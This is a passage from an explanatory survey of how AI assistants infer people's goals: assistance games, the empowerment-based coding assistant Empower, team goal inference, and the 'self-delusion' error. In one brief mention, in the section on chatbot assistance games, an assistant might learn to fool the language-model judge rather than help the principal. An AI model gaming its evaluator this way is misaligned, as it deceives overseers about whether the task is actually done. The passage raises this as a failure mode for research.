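Running the two parts in turn, so that the robot updates its estimate whenever it gets new information, would not fix this. The part that bakes would still plan as if the robot would never learn anything more. If the crust were ready while Alice was still at work, the robot would put in the most likely filling instead of waiting for her. In an assistance game, one plan covers both learning and acting, so the robot can account for the benefit of waiting.

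Combining the two also helps the robot decide what to ask. A reward learner that tries to infer the whole reward function might ask Alice what colour she would paint her house, or where she would hide if Martians landed, since both answers are part of her preferences. An assistant that plans ahead can predict that it is unlikely to need these answers, and it could wait to ask about hiding until Martians appeared.

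Shah's third point is that an assistant can learn and help within the same task. If it sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl straight away. A reward learner could help only the next time, after watching her make a whole pie.

Emmons and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Woodward and others trained neural networks to play an assistance game. As the theory predicts, the networks developed ways to share information, seek it out, and answer questions.

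The advantage disappears if all the communication happens before the assistant starts to act. Shah says assistance is then equivalent to reward learning, given suitable technical definitions. He also distinguishes what a system does from how it was trained. Human feedback could in principle train a robot that makes the crust first and asks about the filling later. So the problem Laidlaw and colleagues describe comes more from how RLHF usually works, especially the rating of single replies, than from the use of human feedback.

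Shah acknowledges that his argument compares ideal agents and leaves open how to build them. To help within the first task, an assistant also needs a good idea of what people are likely to want before any of them does anything. In Minecraft, this came from the training houses. Shah suggests that a household robot could get some of it from the state of the home. If a vase stands unbroken on a table in a busy room, people have probably taken care not to break it. This inference is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that uses only the final result of people's behaviour. The robot must already know how the world works, including that vases break easily and are hard to mend.

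### A conversation as an assistance game

Laidlaw and colleagues also describe how to train a chatbot this way, though they have not tried it:

1. The principal and the assistant take turns to send messages, which are their actions. The state is the conversation so far.
2. The goals come from a large collection of written descriptions of tasks that people might want done. The assistant doesn't see the description.
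3. A language model plays the principal. It receives the description and behaves like a person who wants that task done. Training it on real conversations could make it more realistic.
4. When the conversation ends, another language model reads the description and judges whether the task is complete.

A programming version could use a set of tests as the goal. The finished program would earn a reward for passing them.

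Because the reward comes at the end of the conversation, the assistant would get a higher reward for asking a question that delays the answer but improves it. Fooling the simulated principal would not help if the judge could detect that the task was unfinished. In the programming version, hidden tests would reward the assistant for fixing bugs that the principal hadn't noticed.

But each part of this recipe could fail. The judge is also a language model, so an assistant might learn to fool the judge instead of the principal. The judge also can't reward anything the written description leaves out. And the Minecraft results suggest that the choice of simulated principal matters a great deal. A language model that always explains its task clearly would train an assistant to expect clear explanations, just as training with reward-maximising builders produced assistants suited to people who never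 hesitate.

A chatbot trained this way would also lack AssistanceZero's separate prediction of the goal, which AssistanceZero uses in its search and researchers can inspect. The training rewards the chatbot only for how the conversation turns out. It might learn to keep track of several possible goals, or it might learn a habit of asking a question or two before answering. These could look alike in training but lead to different behaviour in an unfamiliar situation.

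### Helping without working out the goal

Other researchers avoid inferring the goal. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) argue that even a slightly wrong reward function can lead an assistant to do serious harm. Skalse and Abate's results about small errors support this worry, at least in the worst case. Myers and Ellis's assistant instead tries to increase the person's *empowerment*, which measures how much their actions can affect what happens next.

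The standard definition uses *mutual information*, the amount that knowing one thing tells us about another:

empowerment = the highest possible mutual information between the person's next n actions and the state that follows them

When each action has only one possible outcome, a person's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states they can reach. If someone is in a hall where all the doors are locked, they can only stay where they are, so their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. An assistant can help by unlocking three doors, even without knowing which room the person wants. The person can then stay or go into any of three rooms, so their empowerment rises to log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

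*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) adds the person's empowerment, weighted by a number c, to an assistant's ordinary reward, which covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions. Calculating empowerment exactly is practical only in simple environments, so the paper uses an approximation elsewhere. Myers and colleagues developed a version that can look several steps ahead.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that help people write code. Programmers complain that such assistants often begin well and then write a long passage based on a wrong assumption. The researchers trained an assistant to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

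Their method, called Empower, takes an existing program and cuts it off at a random point. A language model then estimates how likely each of the following words (or parts of words) was. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose overall probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four words had probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30:

| Words written | Overall probability |
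|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.23 |

With a threshold of 0.80, about what Ellis and colleagues used in their simulations, the assistant would learn to write two words and stop.

The connection with empowerment is an inequality:

information that the next word gives about the later text ≤ uncertainty about the next word

Choosing a predictable word gives the programmer very little influence over the rest of the program, so the assistant may as well write it. But a word that is hard to predict may not give the programmer much influence either. For example, the assistant would stop and leave a hard-to-predict variable name to the programmer, even if the name made no difference to what the program does.

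Empower is more like goal inference than its description suggests. Code is predictable when nearly every program that someone might be writing needs it, like the crust that all three pies need. The method still requires a model of what people are likely to type, although it doesn't have to identify what they are trying to achieve. However, it can't distinguish a predictable step from a predictable mistake, so if most programmers make the same mistake at a certain point, the assistant learns to make it for them.

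### Eighteen programmers

Ellis and colleagues tested Empower on 554 competitive programming problems, with a language model playing the programmer. In each round the assistant suggested some code, and the simulated programmer accepted or rejected it, then wrote a little more. The programmer's success rate was on average 192 per cent higher with Empower than with an assistant fine-tuned on ordinary continuations. A language model also wrote the training programs, so this part of the work used no human data beyond what the models had already learned from.

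They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each participant spent 25 minutes on a problem alone and 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was trained with Empower, using a much bolder threshold of about 0.06. The other was the same language model without this training, limited to short suggestions.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
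| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were all statistically significant. Participants also tended to find Empower's suggestions more relevant, but that difference could have been due to chance. They rejected more than nine out of ten suggestions from each assistant. Because Empower made fewer suggestions, participants accepted fewer of them in total, about 17 per person compared with about 21 for the other assistant.

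The study shows that people prefer an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner. It doesn't show that empowerment works better than inferring the goal, because neither assistant tried to infer the goal or could ask about it. The assistants were also small models that completed bits of code, whereas many coding assistants now carry out whole tasks. On such tasks, an assistant that stopped at every real choice would leave much of the work to the programmer.

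### Guess, ask or stop

Ellis and colleagues avoid questions because questions interrupt people, while Shah's robot asks about the filling because the answer is useful enough to justify asking. A small calculation shows when an assistant should ask. Suppose it has a guess about which function a programmer wants next. Writing the right function saves the programmer 10 minutes, and writing the wrong one wastes 20. Answering a question takes the programmer 2 minutes and ensures that the assistant writes the right function.

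| Chance that the guess is right | Write it now | Ask first | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | saves 8.5 minutes | saves 8 | 0 |
| 60% | wastes 2 minutes | saves 8 | 0 |

An assistant that maximises the expected time saved should write the function if it is 95 per cent sure and ask if it is 60 per cent sure. If a question broke the programmer's concentration and took up 12 minutes, asking would waste 2 minutes overall, and the assistant should stop when it is only 60 per cent sure. An assistance game can therefore produce the same restraint as Empower when questions take up a lot of the programmer's time, and still let the assistant ask when they take little.

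That depends on the assistant's confidence matching its accuracy. If it is 95 per cent sure but right only 60 per cent of the time, it will write the function, expecting to save 8.5 minutes, and waste 2 minutes on average. Empower also relies on estimated probabilities, and an overconfident language model would make it write too much. But Empower predicts only the next stretch of text, and the programmer's typing soon shows whether the prediction was right. An assistant that infers a goal may act on a mistaken guess for much longer before the principal does anything that reveals the error.

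## How does an observer infer the joint goal of a team?

An observer looks down on a maze with four gems. A principal can walk straight to the green gem. The other three gems and an assistant are behind a red door and a blue door. The assistant may open doors and hand over keys but may not pick up gems. It walks past the nearest gem and picks up a blue key. This would be puzzling if the assistant were acting alone, since it gets nothing from the key. If the assistant and the principal are a team, it suggests that they want a gem near the blue door.

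The observer is a third party who takes no part in the game. From everything the team members do and say, the observer tries to infer the *joint goal*, the one they all pursue together. This requires a theory of how one goal produces the actions of several people, some of whom may not know the goal, whereas inverse planning for a single agent requires a theory of how one person's goal produces that person's actions.

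### What a full model would have to track

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) describes what a complete theory would involve. If the assistant doesn't know the goal at first, its actions depend on what it believes the goal is, so the observer has to model that belief and how it changes as the assistant watches the principal. The principal may choose words to correct the belief, and the assistant may take this into account when interpreting them. The observer then has to model every level of their reasoning about each other, with both literal and pedagogic principals.

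The number of combinations an observer must consider grows quickly. If the observer tracks the assistant's belief about the four gems in steps of 10 per cent, there are 286 possible beliefs and, with four possible goals, 1,144 combinations. If the observer also tracks what the principal thinks the assistant believes, in the same steps, there are 327,184 combinations.

People seem to coordinate without working out what each thinks the other thinks. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* describes one natural way to do this, in which each member asks what *we*, considered as a single agent, should do instead of asking "what do you think that I think?" An observer can simplify the inference in the same way, by treating the team as a single agent.

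### One mind and two bodies

Ying and colleagues' *group-agent model* describes how such a mind would produce what the observer sees:

1. The team has a goal g. In the maze this is one of the four gems, each equally likely at the start.
2. The team forms a joint plan π for reaching g, which covers both members' actions.
3. The principal may say part of the plan aloud, as an instruction u.
4. The principal and the assistant both act on the plan.

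The model treats the joint plan as noisily rational. An action's value is minus the smallest total penalty the team can incur in reaching the gem after starting with that action. The model also assumes that the two take turns, so if each had five possible moves, the planner would compare five options at a time instead of 25 pairs. The planner calculates values only for situations that come up, rather than solving the whole maze in advance.

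Ying and colleagues acknowledge that step 3 is odd. If the principal and the assistant plan as a single agent, the assistant already knows the plan, so the principal has no reason to say anything. They defend the model as an approximation that gives an observer useful answers with much less computation.

### How a language model scores an instruction

To use an instruction as evidence, the observer needs to know how likely the principal would be to give it under each possible goal. The model computes the best joint plan for a gem and keeps only the actions worth mentioning, such as unlocking a door or handing over a key. The principal speaks with probability 0.95 if the plan contains any such actions, and 0.05 otherwise.

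The last part is the wording. Ying and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early large language model, the list of actions and seven examples of actions paired with requests. They then read off the probability it assigned to the sentence the principal had actually used. The language model never has to say which gem the team wants. It only estimates how natural "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" would be as a way of asking for a particular action, and Bayes' rule does the rest:

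P(g | u, a₁, a₂) ∝ P(g) × P(u | π_g) × ∏ₜ P(a₁,ₜ | π_g) P(a₂,ₜ | π_g)

Here π_g is the joint plan for goal g, a₁ and a₂ are the principal's and the assistant's actions, and ∏ₜ means multiplying over all the time steps so far.

In the maze at the start of this section, the cheapest way to the blue or the yellow gem is through the blue door, and the cheapest way to the red gem is through the red one. Say that the principal asks the assistant to unlock the blue door, and later takes a step toward the blue gem. With made-up but plausible probabilities, the observer's belief would change like this:

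| Gem | Before | Probability of the request | After the request | Probability of the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.25 | 0.0200 | 0.49 | 0.7 | 0.77 |
| Yellow | 0.25 | 0.0200 | 0.49 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Red | 0.25 | 0.0010 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Green | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.00 | 0.2 | 0.00 |

Any exact sentence is improbable because there are many ways to ask for a door to be opened, but only the ratios between the sentence's probabilities under the different goals affect the result. The request almost rules out two gems but doesn't distinguish between the other two. The step begins to distinguish them.

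### Twenty scenes and 120 people

Ying and colleagues built six mazes and made 20 short scenes from them, each with an instruction at the start. They showed the scenes to 120 people, only half of whom saw the instructions. Each person watched ten scenes, which paused four or five times, and at each pause selected every gem they thought was likely to be the goal.

The model's probabilities correlated with people's average judgements at 0.965 when both had the instructions and at 0.925 when neither did. The next table gives the average probability that people and the model assigned to the true goal:

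| | First pause | Middle | Last pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Model, with instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| People, without | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, without | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

Nobody had moved yet at the first pause, so 0.25 is the result of guessing. People who had seen one sentence and no movement did better (0.51) than people who had watched half the scene without the sentence (0.44). But the sentence alone rarely identified the goal, and both groups scored above 0.9 only after seeing the later actions. People who saw the instructions also agreed with one another more.

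The correlations are slightly weaker evidence for the model than they appear. When Ying and colleagues compared people who had seen the instructions with a version of the model that ignored the instructions, the correlation was still 0.87. By the end of a scene, the principal is walking up to a gem, and almost any sensible method will pick the right one. The researchers also chose the noise level that best fitted people's answers, although the fit stayed good over a wide range of levels.

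A bigger limitation is that the study compares its model only with a version without language, not with a fuller model that represents what each member believes. The experiment shows that treating a team as one mind is good enough to match human observers in these scenes, but not how much accuracy an observer loses by ignoring those individual beliefs. It also provides little evidence about real teams, because the researchers wrote the instructions and produced the movements themselves, partly with a planner and partly by hand.

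Ying and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The model can go wrong if the principal stands still for a few extra turns, because it assumes a rational team wouldn't waste them. It also doesn't allow for a principal who prefers to leave most of the walking to the assistant. The researchers decided by hand which actions were worth mentioning, and the imagined speaker always describes the most efficient plan and never forgets part of it. A more thoughtful speaker would consider which plans the listener might expect and mention what distinguishes the real one. In the maze above, that speaker would say something that told blue apart from yellow.

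### When each member has a separate reward

The group-agent model assumes that there is one team with one goal. An older approach gives each member a reward function and combines these into the team's objective. Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues (2010), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this approach to four simulated traffic signals. Each signal has its own reward, and a central controller, which the observer can't see, maximises a weighted sum of the four rewards.

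Each signal has 81 possible states, so the four together have about 43 million. Natarajan and colleagues split the problem into four small ones by assuming that the weights were equal and that each signal's state could be treated separately. They watched signals that followed hand-written rules, inferred the rewards, and trained a new controller on those rewards. The new controller kept traffic queues much shorter than the hand-written rules had, mainly because those rules served one direction and let cars pile up elsewhere.

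This works for traffic signals because each one has its own objective. It would work badly in the maze. An observer who explained the assistant's behaviour separately would conclude that the assistant likes unlocking doors and giving away keys. That conclusion might predict the assistant's next move, but it would miss the reason for the move and wouldn't help predict what the assistant would do in a maze without doors.

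Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, also infer a reward function for each member, but they don't assume that teammates know each other's goals at the start. The members work these out by watching one another and adapt as they go, so the observer has to model that process, which the group-agent model leaves out. This suits teams of near-strangers, where treating the team as a single mind is least plausible.

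### Who is on the team?

An observer may not know who is cooperating with whom. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) studied this with a hunting game for three hunters. A hunter can catch a hare alone for 1 point. A stag is worth 20 points, shared between the hunters who catch it, but at least two must enter its square at the same time. A hunter who walks past a hare towards a stag is therefore probably counting on a partner.

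The model makes plans for each possible way of dividing the hunters into teams. Hunters on the same team plan as one agent that maximises their combined reward. A hunter outside the team treats the others as a predictable part of the environment and plans the best response to them. The observer calculates how likely each hunter's moves are under each arrangement and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each arrangement.

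Shum and colleagues showed nine scenes to 37 people, who rated how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. The model's answers were close to theirs. A single move was often enough to show who was working together, though that impression could change as soon as a hunter reversed course. In one scene, two hunters seemed to be cornering a stag, but the model stopped treating them as a team when one turned aside for a hare. The model was usually more confident than people. In one scene, people were quicker to see a partnership, perhaps because they expect cooperation and the model started out neutral.

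The method scales poorly, as Shum and colleagues acknowledge, because three hunters can be grouped into teams in five ways, but five hunters can be grouped in 52 ways and ten in 115,975. They suggest that people narrow the options with visible clues such as clothing or language, which is fast but can produce bias. In their scenes, hunters who cooperate also end up in the same place, which helps an observer identify the teams. That clue can be missing in the gem maze, where the assistant may have to walk away from the principal to help.

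### A team that each member imagines

The members of a team can also think of the team as a single mind. In the *Imagined We* model, each member imagines an agent called "We" that controls everybody, and infers what We wants from what all the members have done so far. No such agent exists, and each member may imagine a slightly different one. The team has a joint goal once these versions agree.

Tang and others first tried the model in 2020 with two simulated partners. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting*, extended it to three hunters chasing stags that run faster than they do. At each moment, every hunter does the following:

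1. Pick a stag at random, according to the current belief about which one We are after.
2. Plan how all three hunters should chase that stag.
3. Carry out one's own part of the plan.
4. Watch what all three actually did, and update the belief by Bayes' rule.

If two hunters happen to start chasing the same stag, the third sees that both moves fit that goal and becomes more likely to pick it next time. The group can therefore commit to a stag because of an early coincidence, without anyone proposing it.

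Tang and colleagues compared this model with 11 teams of three people who could not communicate, and with a *reward-sharing* model, in which hunters learn by trial and error and all receive the team's reward but do not represent a joint goal. With one stag, the two models are identical by design. As the number of stags rose to two and then four, the reward-sharing team earned less and less, the Imagined We team held steady, and the human teams did best of all with four.

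The people may have done better than the model because they were more flexible. The model always sends all three hunters after one stag, but people may have realised that two were enough and let the third go after another stag.

Tang and colleagues also measured how evenly each team's catches were spread over the stags, as a sign of how well the team kept to one goal. With two stags, the reward-sharing team's catches were the most spread out, as expected. With four stags, they were the least spread out, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that this team was the least consistent.

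*Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an "Imagined We"*, a larger study published in 2025, also put the models into teams with people. Mixed teams of people and Imagined We hunters performed about as well as all-human teams, and people found the experience of playing in them similar. Replacing more of the humans with reward-sharing hunters made both the results and the experience worse. This is better evidence for the Imagined We model than a correlation with observers' ratings, because the model had to infer the goal of real teammates quickly enough to help them reach it.

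Words can help partners agree faster. In *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated a pair in which only one partner knows which item to fetch and can name only its colour or its shape. With nine items, every such signal fits at least two of them. The listener narrows the choice by considering which item the pair would do best to have the listener fetch. If one red item lies next to the speaker and another next to the listener, "red" probably means the one next to the listener, since the speaker would have fetched the other. Pairs that reasoned this way achieved 71.5 per cent of the best possible score. Pairs whose listener considered only the meaning of the signal achieved 3.7 per cent, mostly because the speaker gave up on signalling. Ying and colleagues based their treatment of instructions on the part of this model that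 describes the listener.

### Pairs with and without a leader

The principal knows the goal from the start in the gem maze, but nobody does in the hunting game. Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022), in *Interactive Inference*, simulated both cases with one model. Two agents start at opposite ends of a small maze and succeed if they press the same button, red or blue. Each agent updates its belief about the joint goal by watching the other move, and chooses routes by how well they reach the preferred outcome and reduce uncertainty.

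Without a leader, both agents begin by considering the colours equally likely. One tends to follow the other until they settle on a colour, and after that they rarely fail. When the researchers abruptly changed one agent's mind, the pair usually needed one or a few rounds to agree again. When the researchers stopped the agents from inferring anything from each other's positions, the pair kept switching between colours, even though both still found out after each round whether they had succeeded.

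In the other version, one agent, the leader, knows that the button has to be red. The shortest route takes three moves, but it runs down the middle of the maze and reveals the colour only on the last move. A route round the edge takes five moves and indicates red much earlier. Leaders mostly took the longer route at first and switched to the short one after about ten rounds, once their partners had inferred the colour. Maisto and colleagues report a similar pattern in an experiment with people in the same kind of maze.

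The leader teaches its partner without being separately instructed to. It is certain about its own button but not about its partner's, and it treats both as parts of one joint goal, so it reduces its own uncertainty by making its partner certain. The principal in a CIRL game instead teaches because a better-informed assistant earns more of the shared reward.

The group-agent model treats the team as a single mind, which has nobody to inform, so an observer using it would have to treat the leader's detour as a mistake. In this maze the observer would probably still infer the right goal, because continuing round the edge would be an even worse mistake for a team that wants blue. But the observer would learn less from the detour than someone who recognised it as a signal.

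### Language models as observers

Many tests of whether AI models understand groups use questions that an observer could answer without working out the group's joint goal. According to a comparison in *SoMi-ToM* (2025), one such test, MuMA-ToM, has 900 multiple-choice questions about two agents' beliefs, their social goals, and what each believes about the other's goals. Other tests have questions about whether one figure is helping or hindering another.

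Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, used the gem maze again, with 30 new scenes of a principal and an assistant, along with several single-agent tasks. Their system uses a language model that also accepts images to turn the written rules and pictures into a small formal model of the maze and the agents. A separate program then runs the Bayesian inference. In the 2023 study, people had to build the maze model by hand.

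Across all the tasks combined, this system matched human judgements better than OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did when they reasoned step by step in words. The system used Gemini 2.0 Flash as its language model, so the gain did not come from a stronger one. Gemini also did significantly worse than the inference program when the researchers gave it the finished formal model and had it estimate the answers directly, so reading the pictures was not its only difficulty. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the result may not hold for later ones. A model that inferred goals more accurately than people do could also score lower, because the score measures agreement with people.

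Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, test models as members of the pair instead. Two agents cooperate or compete using speech, movement, gaze and facial expression. The study ran 200 trials with each of 13 models, 11 of which can process images. Most could not produce movements and glances that pointed consistently in one direction. Even when such signals were present, the image-processing models failed to interpret the other agent's behaviour and react to it. Because each model is scored on how it acts, one that understood its partner but didn't use that understanding could fail in the same way.

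## How does inferring a principal's goal differ from inferring a team's?

An assistant inferring its principal's goal uses much the same tools as an onlooker inferring a team's goal: a planner, noisy rationality and Bayes' rule. In the gem maze, they may even be looking at the same two figures. But if the assistant uses the onlooker's formula, it can become certain of something it has only guessed. The table shows how the two problems differ.

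| | Assistant inferring a principal's goal | Onlooker inferring a team's joint goal |
|---|---|---|
| Who infers | a member of the pair, who must also act | someone outside, who only watches |
| Who knows the goal at the start | only the principal | every member, according to the group-agent model |
| Whose actions are evidence | the principal's | every member's |
| Does the inference change the behaviour? | yes, because the principal reacts to the assistant and may teach it | no |

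### Why the assistant's own actions drop out

In a CIRL game, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it, the principal's policy depends on the history of play and the goal θ, while the assistant's policy depends only on the history. Write h for the history up to the present round. If the goal is θ, the probability of what happens in the round is

P(a_H | h, θ) × P(a_R | h) × T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R)

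These are the probabilities of the principal's action, the assistant's action and the next state. Only the first depends on θ. The second and third factors are the same for every goal, so they cancel from Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ P(a_H | h, θ) × old belief in θ

This is true however the assistant chooses its actions. For example, it might pick a goal at random, in proportion to its belief in each goal, and act as if that goal were right. Given the same history, it would have been just as likely to pick that goal if the principal had wanted something else.

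The team formula used by Ying and colleagues has a factor for each member:

new belief in g ∝ P(a₁ | π_g) × P(a₂ | π_g) × old belief in g

In this model, the probability of the assistant's action, a₂, depends on the goal because both members follow π_g, the joint plan for goal g.

### Treating a guess as evidence

Suppose an assistant in the kitchen gives soup a probability of 0.60 and a sandwich 0.40. It can't wait, so it prepares a tomato. Under a joint plan for soup, the assistant's part would be a tomato with probability 0.9, and under a joint plan for a sandwich, 0.1. If the assistant applies the team formula to itself, its belief in soup rises to

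0.60 × 0.9 / (0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.1) = 0.93

After a second tomato, it rises to 0.99. The principal has done nothing in the meantime, so the belief should still be 0.60.

The mistake also makes the assistant hard to correct. If the principal now does something nine times as likely when they want a sandwich as when they want soup, the assistant's belief in soup should fall from 0.60 to 0.14. But if the mistake has already raised that belief to 0.99, it falls only to 0.93.

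An assistant's own inaction can mislead it in the same way. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that notices it hasn't moved so far, concludes that the principal must want something that needs no help, and so has a reason to keep still. Ying and colleagues had already addressed this in a footnote to their 2023 paper, writing that an assistant that uses their model should not condition on its own actions.

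The problem is older than either paper and isn't specific to assistants. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) illustrates it with a statistician who fits a model to data and then uses the model to generate more data. The simulated data reflect what the model already contains, so she would never use them to update it.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call the mistake *self-delusion* and illustrate it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A system learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The system then has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random and infers that the prize is there, because the expert opens box 1 only when it holds the prize. The system therefore assigns a probability of 1 to winning, when the true probability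 is one half.

They fix this by treating the system's own action as an *intervention*, written do(a). When the expert opens box 1, the choice is evidence of the prize's position because the position caused it. The system's own choice of box 1 has no such connection to the prize, so the factor for that choice drops out of Bayes' rule. CIRL gets the same result from its definition of the assistant's policy.

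Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot, built on a language model, that invents a menu item and then takes its own sentence as evidence of what is on the menu. An assistant that works by predicting what a well-informed helper would say next could make the same mistake about a person's goal. Once it has written "since you want soup", those words are part of the text it predicts from, so it may take them as evidence that the person wants soup.

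### When the onlooker makes the same mistake

An onlooker is right to treat the assistant's actions as evidence of the goal if the assistant knows the goal. If the assistant is still guessing, and the onlooker has seen everything the assistant has seen, the assistant's actions add nothing to what the onlooker already knows about the goal.

Let the onlooker give the blue gem a probability of 0.60 and the red gem 0.40, and then see the assistant go for the blue key. An assistant that knows the goal does this with probability 0.9 if the goal is blue and 0.1 if it is red. An assistant that doesn't know acts on the likelier goal, so it does this with probability 0.9 in both cases. What the onlooker should conclude depends on how likely the assistant is to know:

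| Chance that the assistant knows the goal | Belief in blue after it goes for the blue key |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.73 |
| 0% | 0.60 |

The group-agent model always gives the answer in the top row. That did little harm in the experiment by Ying and colleagues, because they planned both figures' routes to a chosen gem. The assistant therefore moved as if it knew the goal, even where the story suggested it was relying on an instruction. The experiment can't show how the model would do with an assistant that was really guessing the goal.

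The error also changes the relative odds of two goals only if the assistant's action is more likely under one than the other. Suppose the principal has asked for the blue door, and both the blue and the yellow gem are behind it. When the assistant walks to that door, the onlooker becomes overconfident that the goal isn't red, but the odds between blue and yellow don't change.

### When counting one's own actions is useful

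In some models of teamwork, each member deliberately treats its own actions as evidence about how the team is dividing the work. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, simulated cooks who share a kitchen and can't talk. All of them know the recipe, but nobody has decided who will chop the tomato and who will fetch the plate. In their method, *Bayesian Delegation*, each cook keeps a probability for every way of dividing the jobs and updates it from everybody's actions, including its own. It ignores its own private intentions and uses only what a third party could have seen.

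This helps the cooks agree, because they all draw on the same evidence. Pairs using the method finished in 35.3 steps on average, compared with 37.6 for pairs that never updated their beliefs from each other's behaviour and 71.1 for pairs in which each cook took whichever job it could finish fastest.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite this method and an early version of the Imagined We model as cases where team members wrongly use an onlooker's formula. The objection is right for an assistant serving a principal, but the cooks have a different problem, because no correct division of jobs exists before they start. A cook who starts chopping the tomato helps make chopping that cook's job. Ortega and colleagues say that an action counts as evidence of a hidden fact if it comes before that fact and helps settle it. *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation* uses the same effect to have hunters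 settle on a joint intention "from randomness". In a CIRL game, the principal has a goal before anybody moves, and the assistant's confidence can't change it.

### What an assistant can learn from the reaction

The assistant's action can still lead to evidence, because the principal sees it and may respond. In Ortega and colleagues' example, opening the box shows what is inside. But in a CIRL game, the assistant never sees the reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and the two actions. The assistant can therefore learn whether its guess was right only from the principal's reaction.

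Not reacting counts too. Say that the assistant, with its belief in soup at 0.60, prepares a tomato while the principal watches. A principal who wanted a sandwich would object 80 per cent of the time, and one who wanted soup would object by mistake 5 per cent of the time. If the principal says nothing, the belief in soup becomes

0.60 × 0.95 / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20) = 0.88

This resembles the jump to 0.93, but it is justified here because a principal with the other goal would probably have spoken up. If the principal isn't watching half the time, the belief should rise only to 0.71. If the principal has left the room, it should stay at 0.60. An assistant that works overnight learns nothing from the lack of complaints until somebody looks at the results.

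### A joint plan with only one witness

An assistant can keep the simplicity of the group-agent model and avoid the mistake by assuming that the principal has a plan for both of them, and inferring that plan from the principal's words and actions alone. This assumption is plausible because the principal may well think in terms of "we".

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built such an assistant, called CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search). Like the group-agent model, it scores the principal's moves and instructions under each joint plan, but it treats its own moves as interventions. It then takes the action with the lowest expected penalty, averaged over the goals that remain possible.

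CLIPS also relaxes some assumptions of the 2023 model. It considers 33 values of β instead of one. In the maze, it allows for principals who prefer to leave more of the work to the assistant. It also models an instruction as mentioning only part of the plan, so if the principal asks for one red key but needs two, CLIPS can fetch both.

The tests included 30 problems in the gem maze and 25 in VirtualHome, a simulated household. In one household problem, the principal puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to work out that this means three of each. In one maze problem, the principal asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two. CLIPS picks the one that leads to both of the gems the principal might want.

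For the maze problems, another 100 people said which gems the principal might want and how the assistant should help. The table compares their answers with those of CLIPS and several simpler methods.

| Maze problems | Probability given to the true gem | Share of the right keys and doors chosen | Length of the resulting plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 1.00 |
| Same method, words only | 0.55 | 83% | 1.26 |
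| Same method, actions only | 0.31 | 40% | 1.68 |
| Takes instructions literally, by the shortest route | – | 54% | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 37% | – |
| People, on average | 0.67 | 85% | – |

CLIPS needed both words and actions to do well, including in the household, where it gave the true goal a probability of 0.63 with both, 0.37 with words alone and 0.25 with actions alone. In the maze, its judgements correlated closely with people's, at 0.93 for the goal and 0.96 for the help. GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model from 2023, is too old for us to infer much about current models from its score.

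These results support combining words with actions, but they don't show how much the correction for self-delusion helps, because no version of the assistant in the comparison counted its own actions as evidence. CLIPS also formed its belief before it began to help and kept that belief fixed, so its own actions had little chance to distort it. And the principal it helped was a simulation that followed a joint plan, which is how CLIPS models people.

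CLIPS is simple, but it leaves out teaching. Like the group-agent model, it treats an instructive detour as a mistake. If it had only the principal's moves to learn from, it would face the same limit as a literal assistant in Lazarski and Fisac's building game. An instruction could overcome that limit, but CLIPS assumes that the principal mentions a random selection of the important steps, while a good teacher would mention the steps that distinguish the goal from others. The assistant that Fisac and colleagues describe learns more from a principal who teaches, but it has to solve for both players' policies together.

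CLIPS doesn't act to learn more about the goal, either. It chooses each action as if the goal were about to become known, so it assigns no value to asking a question or finding out which way the principal will turn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest having it plan over its own future beliefs. CLIPS also has to list every possible goal, which it could not do for the houses in Minecraft.

### Choosing what there is to see

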